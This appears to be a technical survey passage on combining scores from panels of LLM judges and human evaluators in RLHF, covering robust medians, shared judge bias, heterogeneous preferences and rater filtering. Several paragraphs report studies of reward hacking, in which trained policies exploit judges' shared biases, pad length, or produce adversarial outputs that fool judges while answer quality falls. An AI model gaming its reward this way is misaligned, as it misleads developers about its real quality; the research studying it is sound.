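Suppose three judges score two attributes from 0 to 5 and give (3, 3), (2, 3) and (0, 5). The mean is (1.67, 3.67) and the geometric median is (2, 3). If a faulty program reads the last judge's scores as (0, 500), the mean becomes (1.67, 168.67), while the geometric median moves only to about (2.5, 3.3).

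Acharya and colleagues prove that the mean's bias has no upper limit if even a small fraction α of scores is corrupt, and that adding judges does not help. Their proof assumes that a corrupt judge can return a score arbitrarily far from the truth. If the program rejects scores outside a scale from 0 to 4, the bias is at most 4α, or 1.2 when 30% of the scores are corrupt. Binary votes are always bounded, and their geometric median is the majority vote, so RoPoLL gives no extra protection to a developer who collects votes.

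The experiments used thirteen open-weight models on three data sets with reference scores. Most of the comparisons involved panels of three. Acharya and colleagues replaced each judge's scores with corrupt ones at random, at rates from 0% to 50%, in four ways:

- all zeros, as when a program fails to read a judge's answer
- the reference scores turned upside down
- the highest or lowest score on each attribute, chosen at random
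- values far outside the scale, with a heavy-tailed distribution

The geometric median helped most with the out-of-scale values. On HelpSteer2, which uses a scale from 0 to 4, the mean's typical error reached 4,951 at a corruption rate of 40%. The geometric median's was 9.2, which is still too large to be useful. At that rate, at least two of the three judges are corrupt 35% of the time, which leaves the median without an honest majority. Limiting the scores to the permitted range would have kept either method's error on any attribute to 4 or less.

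The test with random extremes is more informative because the corrupt scores stay within the scale. With 30% of scores corrupted, a panel of three small models had an error of 1.18 using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the mean. Both were lower than the 1.55 error of Mistral Large 3, which has eighteen times as many parameters. But Mistral Large 3 was the only evaluator in its test, and 30% of its scores were also corrupted, so the comparison mostly shows the benefit of using more than one evaluator.

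With zeros and inverted scores, the two methods were within about 0.3 of each other. When no scores were corrupt, the geometric median's error was usually less than 1% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. The mean was also slightly better when Acharya and colleagues replaced judges' scores with the reference scores plus random noise. In that test, all the methods improved as the noisy scores became more common, presumably because these scores were closer to the reference than the judges' own.

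Whether a robust average is worth using depends on how often real judges fail. Across the thirteen models, a program failed to read 0.6% of the judges' answers on HelpSteer2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer3, where the smallest model's failure rate was 33%. A program can detect most unreadable answers and leave them out, which is simpler than any robust average. The geometric median is more useful for failures that look like valid scores.

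Taking the median doesn't protect against errors that most of the panel shares. If two of three judges overrate the same answer, the median will be too high as well. Acharya and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between one judge being close to the reference score and another being close, which makes three judges equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Using more than three judges didn't noticeably improve their results.

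### Training a policy on a panel

The nine-judge study and the RoPoLL experiments test how well panels evaluate fixed outputs. Training is harder on a panel, because the policy changes its outputs in whatever direction raises the score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Averaging over a panel reduces the noise and any bias that only one judge has. Let $B(\theta)$ be the average bias that remains because all the judges share it. Training then follows

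$$\nabla J(\theta) + \nabla B(\theta)$$

where $J$ is the policy's true expected reward. Early in training, the first term may be much larger. As the policy approaches the best quality it can reach, $\nabla J$ shrinks towards zero, and the updates increasingly follow the shared bias.

The judges' scores alone can't reveal this bias. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this by moving an arbitrary amount from the judges' shared error to the true quality, which leaves every score unchanged. For example, if all nine judges rate long answers one point higher, long answers may be one point better or the judges may share a bias. The judges disagree by the same amount in both cases, so low disagreement is not evidence that the panel is right.

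Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much a search can exploit such errors. If a program generates $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, the panel overrates the chosen answer by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

on average, where $v$ is the variance of the panel's average error and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. (The formula leaves out any constant error that applies to every answer to the prompt.) Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of one point. With 32 answers, the bound is 0.88 for nine independent judges and 1.78 for nine judges with a correlation of 0.39. An unlimited panel with the same correlation would still have a bound of 1.65.

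In the main test, five automated judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems, and the panel picked a correct one by average score for 10%. Panels of five chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and they overrated their choices less. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain mean. A follow-up with three DPO training runs was inconclusive.

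In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, directly on scores from a panel of two judges. The judges rated each response to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. The method, RaRE, changes the plain average of the judges' scores in two ways.

The program gives more weight to a judge whose rating is less uncertain. It reads the probability that the judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5, calculates the mean and variance, and sets the weight to 1 / (1 + variance). A judge that puts all its probability on 4 gets a weight of 1. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4 has a mean of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The weighted average of the two means is 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

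RaRE also drops responses on which the judges strongly disagree. In the medical runs, strong disagreement meant a difference of more than 1.2 points on the five-point scale. The program replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group, so its advantage is zero and it has no effect on the update. The table gives scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where the untrained model scored 0.257.

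| Judges during training | How the program combined their ratings | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | single judge | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | single judge | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | plain mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | plain mean, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | plain mean, disagreements dropped | 0.295 |
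| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | weighted by confidence, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging Gemini's ratings with DeepSeek's gave a worse policy than using DeepSeek alone, which fits Kohli's finding that a panel can do worse than its best member. The full RaRE method gave the best policy in the table. GPT-4o mini both trained and graded that policy, but RaRE still ranked first when a model from another family graded the responses.

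Liu and colleagues call dropping disagreements the most effective part of the method, but the evidence for this is mixed. It raised the score by four points with the first pair of judges. With plain averaging, though, the second pair scored 0.295 after dropping disagreements, lower than either judge alone. The results also followed no clear pattern as the threshold changed. On a subset of 1,000 questions, the policy scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% of the responses dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. Disagreement doesn't explain why dropping 2% would hurt and dropping 5% would help. Differences between training runs are a more likely cause, in which case a lead of 0.025 is weak evidence. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Liu and colleagues did repeat each run five times. RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically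 significant.

Dropping items on which the judges disagree removes many errors. In Kohli's MNLI data, the panel was right on 91% of unanimous items and only 63% of the rest. But all the judges share every error that remains. The filter also removes cases where one judge correctly spots a problem that another misses, a risk that Liu and colleagues warn about in the context of safety.

The experiment did not directly test whether the policy learned to exploit shared errors, but the change in response length hints that it did. Before training, 4% of the model's responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training with a single judge, 16% did with Gemini, 43% with GPT-4o mini, 76% with DeepSeek and 97% with gpt-oss-120b. Since training with any of these judges made responses longer, averaging their ratings probably would not remove the pressure toward length. Some of the extra length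 may have been useful medical detail, but most of it was probably unnecessary, because a length penalty brought GPT-4o mini's figure down to 0.2% without lowering the policy's score. Such a penalty requires the developer to know about the bias already.

Stronger evidence comes from policies trained with one judge and checked by another. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies learned to get nearly the highest possible reward from every training judge. A separate, stronger judge gave them poor scores when the training judge answered without reasoning first, and higher scores when the training judge reasoned. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that policies trained with reasoning judges succeeded partly by producing adversarial outputs, which fooled both the training judge and the stronger judge. A panel of the two would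 therefore have rewarded those outputs as well.

Some exploited errors are specific to one judge or one family of models, and a panel can help with those. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes policies that learned to satisfy more of a judge's criteria for medical consultations while their answers got worse. Judges from two other families preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. A judge from the training judge's family also detected the decline but found it smaller. The share of physician-written criteria on which this judge accepted an answer that an outside judge rejected rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterward. Growing disagreement with an outside judge is therefore a useful warning sign, but a developer can see it only by keeping that judge out of training.

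*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter check, which counts a criterion as met only if three frontier models from different companies all agree. This check still misses errors that all three models share with the training judge, so it also needs some human labels or questions with exact answers. The outside standard must be accurate too. Afrin and Shihab show that if a developer treats one stronger judge as the truth, that judge's random errors look the same as errors shared by the whole panel. Using two standards with unrelated errors, such as an answer checker and a separate judge, avoids this problem but needs a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of maths answers for their guarantee and estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000.

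## What a vote share measures when evaluators want different things

Evaluators often want different things, but most of the methods so far estimate one reward gap per pair, as if all honest evaluators shared a single reward function and their votes differed only because of noise, carelessness or a common bias. Suppose half the evaluators value output A 4 points above output B, and the other half value it 2 points below. If each person votes according to the Bradley-Terry model, the first half pick A 98% of the time and the second half pick it 12% of the time. The vote share for A is then 0.55 and its log-odds are 0.20, but the mean reward gap is 1.

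### An average of logistic curves

Let $g_i$ be evaluator $i$'s own reward gap. The expected vote share is the average of $\sigma(g_i)$ over the population, so the inverse link function returns the mean gap only if

$$\mathbb{E}_i[\sigma(g_i)] = \sigma(\mathbb{E}_i[g_i])$$

This usually fails because the logistic curve is steep near zero and almost flat at large gaps. The table shows the results for five populations.

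| Evaluators' reward gaps | Mean gap | Vote share | Log-odds of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% at +4, 50% at −2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 40% at +4, 60% at −2 | 0.40 | 0.46 | −0.14 |
| 40% at +8, 60% at −2 | 2.00 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| 40% at +0.4, 60% at −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Everyone at −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.46 | −0.14 |

In the second row, A has the higher mean reward but gets less than half of the votes, so an update based on this pair moves the policy towards B. Doubling the strength of the minority's preference, as in the third row, hardly changes A's share because the minority still casts only 40% of the votes.

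Collecting more votes makes the reversal more certain. In the second row, B wins a single vote 54% of the time, a majority of 101 votes 76% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 votes 99% of the time. The estimated gap converges to −0.14, which is incorrect if the goal is to estimate the mean.

When every gap is small, as in the fourth row, the problem nearly disappears because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. Zeroth-order methods don't automatically benefit from this, because evaluators vote on outputs, and two nearly identical policies can still produce very different outputs.

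The second and last rows have mean gaps of opposite sign but the same vote share, so one anonymous vote per person cannot distinguish them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows more generally that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous votes.

### Asking the same person again

Repeat votes can tell those two populations apart. Someone with a gap of +4 picks A almost every time, while someone with a gap of −0.14 keeps switching. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeats a developer needs. If a person picks A in $W$ of $d$ votes, one of their methods estimates that person's gap as

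$$\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1W\right)-\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-W}\right)$$

and averages the result over people. This is the average log-odds under a uniform prior, which earlier gave 2.28 for a 5–0 vote. It works here because its expected value is the first $d$ terms of a series for the true log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The missing terms shrink exponentially as $d$ grows. With one vote per person, only the first term remains, so the estimate is the vote margin, which has the wrong sign in the second row of the table. The sign becomes correct at twelve votes per person, and at fifty the estimate is 0.30, while the true mean is 0.40.

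The number of repeats per person grows with $\log(1/\Delta)$, where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward that the developer needs to detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on that. Averaging estimates capped at the largest possible gap would instead need on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats, because the cap biases the estimates. A further version draws the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average.

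The theory assumes that repeat votes are independent, which is doubtful because people remember their earlier answers. Repeat votes are also scarce. On LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, an early data set had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes each on average across all their prompts.

A more practical approach is to learn each person's rewards from their votes on different pairs. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with reward models that share the same features but weight them differently for each person. When individuals have cast too few votes to estimate their own weights, the method fits one model to each cluster of similar people. Larger clusters reduce noise but hide more of the differences between their members.

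### What should the number represent?

Even a developer who knew every evaluator's reward gaps would have to decide how to combine them. At least four methods are defensible, and they can favour different outputs.

The most common practice treats disagreement as error around one right answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this suits only some of the roles evaluators play. Evaluators may be extending the designers' own judgement to new cases, as OpenAI's researchers said they intended when they trained InstructGPT, or giving evidence about a fact. In both roles, a majority vote is a sensible way to cancel mistakes. But if evaluators are giving evidence about a community's preferences, the spread of opinion is what needs measuring, and Coyne recommends keeping the vote share. Evaluators can also have authority as a representative sample of the public, in which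 case the right rule for combining votes depends on what is fair. Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate questions, such as accuracy and offensiveness, and choosing the evaluators' role for each one.

Following the majority can also be a matter of principle, because it gives everyone an equal say and doesn't require anyone to compare the strength of different people's preferences. In the second row of the table, most people prefer B, so a supporter of majority rule would see nothing to correct. However, people who are in the minority on every question never get their way.

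One reason to maximise average reward is that it takes strength of preference into account. Another is that votes reveal each person's rewards only up to an unknown added constant, and many other rules depend on that constant. Suppose output X is worth 1 to one person and 4 to another, and output Y is worth 2 to each. A rule that protects the worst-off person picks Y. Adding 10 to all of the first person's rewards would not change any votes, but the rule would now pick X. X has the higher average both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice.

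That argument deals with the unknown constant but not the unknown scale. Someone with a gap of +4 may care a lot, or may just be unusually consistent about a trivial difference. Averaging the gaps gives consistent people more influence, which is not obviously fairer than giving each person one vote.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much average utility a method that learns from comparisons can lose in the worst case. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority vote, has the best possible guarantee. Its average utility can still fall short of the best achievable by a factor of about half the steepness of the evaluators' preference curves, or a factor of five at a steepness of 10. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee, and its shortfall has no upper limit if the comparison pairs are not drawn independently.

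Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, DPO with anonymous votes ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the chance that a random evaluator prefers the output to a random alternative from the data set. This does not maximise average reward either, and the ranking depends on which alternatives the developer included and how often. In one of their examples, one group gives three outputs rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second output has the highest average reward. DPO prefers it to the first output when the third makes up 2% of the data, but prefers the first when the third makes up 4%.

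### Giving each group its share

The fourth answer is to represent groups in proportion to their size. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the policy should produce A 60% of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how closely an algorithm can approach this when it has only pairwise vote shares and no information about who belongs to which group.

Suppose 45% of evaluators rank three outputs A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 20% rank them C, B, A. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers it to both alternatives, so that group cannot be larger than A's lowest vote share against any alternative. Call this upper limit $u_A$. The algorithm sets each output's probability in proportion to its limit:

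$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

| Output | Evaluators who rank it first | Upper limit $u$ | Probability under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.45 | 37.5% |
| B | 35% | 0.55 | 45.8% |
| C | 20% | 0.20 | 16.7% |

B gets more than its share because many people rank it second, and pairwise votes don't show who ranks it first. Every group's favourite is guaranteed at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of the group's share, which is 83% here. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the votes alone. With two outputs, the limits sum to 1 and the policy is exactly proportional. With $M$ outputs, no algorithm that uses only pairwise votes can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share in all populations, because different populations can produce identical votes.

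Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. B beats A by 55% to 45% and C by 80% to 20%, so a majority rule would always produce B and never A, the largest group's first choice. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportional shares towards the majority's choice.

Their further criticism, that RLHF always picks the winner even after a 51–49 vote, applies only when training has no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With a penalty of strength β and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, the trained policy's odds of producing A are $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is A's vote share. At β = 1 a 60–40 vote produces a 60–40 policy, while at β = 0.1 it produces a 98–2 policy. For two outputs, the penalty strength therefore already controls how proportional the policy is.

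In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's choice beat a random film 78% of the time but gave at least one group's favourite no probability. The proportional policy beat a random film 60% of the time and gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its share. Results with a small language model were less clear. The worst-served group got 14% of its share on prompts where evaluators wanted different levels of expertise, compared with 13% under DPO, and 50% on prompts about style, compared with 38%.

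Proportionality makes most sense for questions of taste. On questions of fact, if a tenth of the evaluators held a false belief, a proportional policy would repeat it in a tenth of its answers.

### Cycles that no reward can fit

Averaging people's rewards always produces a consistent ranking, but pooling their votes may not. Suppose three equally large groups rank three outputs as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two thirds of evaluators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each of those shares implies a reward gap of log 2, or 0.69. Around the cycle, the three gaps add up to 2.08, but the gaps between any three real numbers would add up to zero. A reward model therefore fits these votes best by scoring all three outputs equally and predicting one half for every pair.

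A reward model may also fail because it cannot tell some outputs apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate the two problems exactly. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled preference probability for a pair, and let $\tilde p$ be its average over all pairs that look identical to the model. The amount by which the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss is

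$$\mathbb{E}\left[D(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[D(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\right]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and $\Delta r$ is the predicted reward gap. The first term is the information lost by treating different outputs as the same. The second is the cost of fitting what remains with a single reward, and cycles set a minimum for it that grows with the square of their total log-odds.

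A richer representation reduces the first term but can expose more cycles and increase the second. In experiments with synthetic votes and with people's ratings of jokes and sushi, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. Extra detail is not harmful in itself. In the setting of the theorem, a richer representation contains everything in the poorer one, so a flexible reward model could do equally well without using the new detail. Any rise in the total must therefore come from imperfect fitting or from the limits that the theorem places on the reward. However, a larger reward model cannot remove the loss that cycles cause.

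### Why filters remove minorities

Earlier methods estimated an evaluator's reliability from agreement with the rest of the panel. In the population with 40% at +4 and 60% at −2, suppose many pairs split people the same way. The majority vote for B 88% of the time and the minority 2% of the time, so an agreement filter would remove the minority first. Removing the minority would lower the vote share for A from 0.46 to 0.12 and change the mean gap from +0.4 to −2. A method that allows negative trust could even count the minority's votes for A as votes for B.

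Real data shows the same tendency. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two sets of ratings in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. In one set, 123 people rated harmful language, and in the other, 207 crowd workers answered questions about their work. On the second set, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed, and once they removed more than about 5% of evaluators, the average rating moved away from the honest evaluators' average.

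Most of the spammers gave answers that looked much like everyone else's, although the filters assume that spammers answer at random. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. An evaluator who always clicks the most popular option agrees with the majority quite often and can pass an agreement filter that an honest dissenter fails.

Evaluators can be screened without requiring them to agree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used attention tests during training, asked evaluators to explain 28% of their choices in writing, and removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. A person with unusual tastes can pass such checks by paying attention and giving reasons. *Omni-Reward* (2025) instead dropped 15% of its samples because evaluators could not agree. That is easier to defend there because each comparison came with an explicit written criterion. On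 a question of taste, the same rule would delete the disagreement itself.

Forced choices can also create disagreement where little exists. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most people accepted. This is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would give at least two responses majority support on about 80% of prompts. But it shows that a 50–50 vote can come from people who would be happy with either output, as well as from two groups that each strongly dislike the other's choice.

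### Votes without a stable preference

All four targets assume that a vote records a preference, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it often doesn't. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. In one data set, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another person rated the harm of two almost equivalent requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

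Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent evaluators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. The earlier correction for random votes would not remove a shift in one direction. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The evidence also comes from ratings, and a person whose use of the scale drifts may still compare two outputs consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out these evaluators would produce a better reward model.

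Votes might also depend on the evaluator's state at the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material could make people favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If 20% of votes came from people in that state, and the state raised their probability of choosing such a response by 0.15, the response's vote share would rise by 0.03. Starting from an even split, this would create a reward gap of 0.12, which more votes under the same conditions would not remove. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the favoured response by about 3.3.

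These numbers are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference votes. Researchers could test this with timestamps and evaluator identities. If strain does change votes, they should drift during a session or after many disturbing prompts, even when the types of prompt and the instructions stay the same.

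One reply to such doubts is that an unstable preference can still be informative. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and a soft label can represent that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for judgements that people form on the spot from relevant considerations, but not for answers that reflect no preference or depend on irrelevant wording. They want developers to check for these problems before deciding how to aggregate votes.

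The checks cannot replace that decision, however. Whether to discard a judgement formed on the spot depends on the target, because such a judgement is poor evidence of someone's settled values but may be good evidence of how a user will react to an answer they read once. Even if every unstable vote were removed, the evaluators at +4 and −2 could still consistently disagree. Majority rule would then favour B, average reward would favour A, and a proportional policy would produce both.
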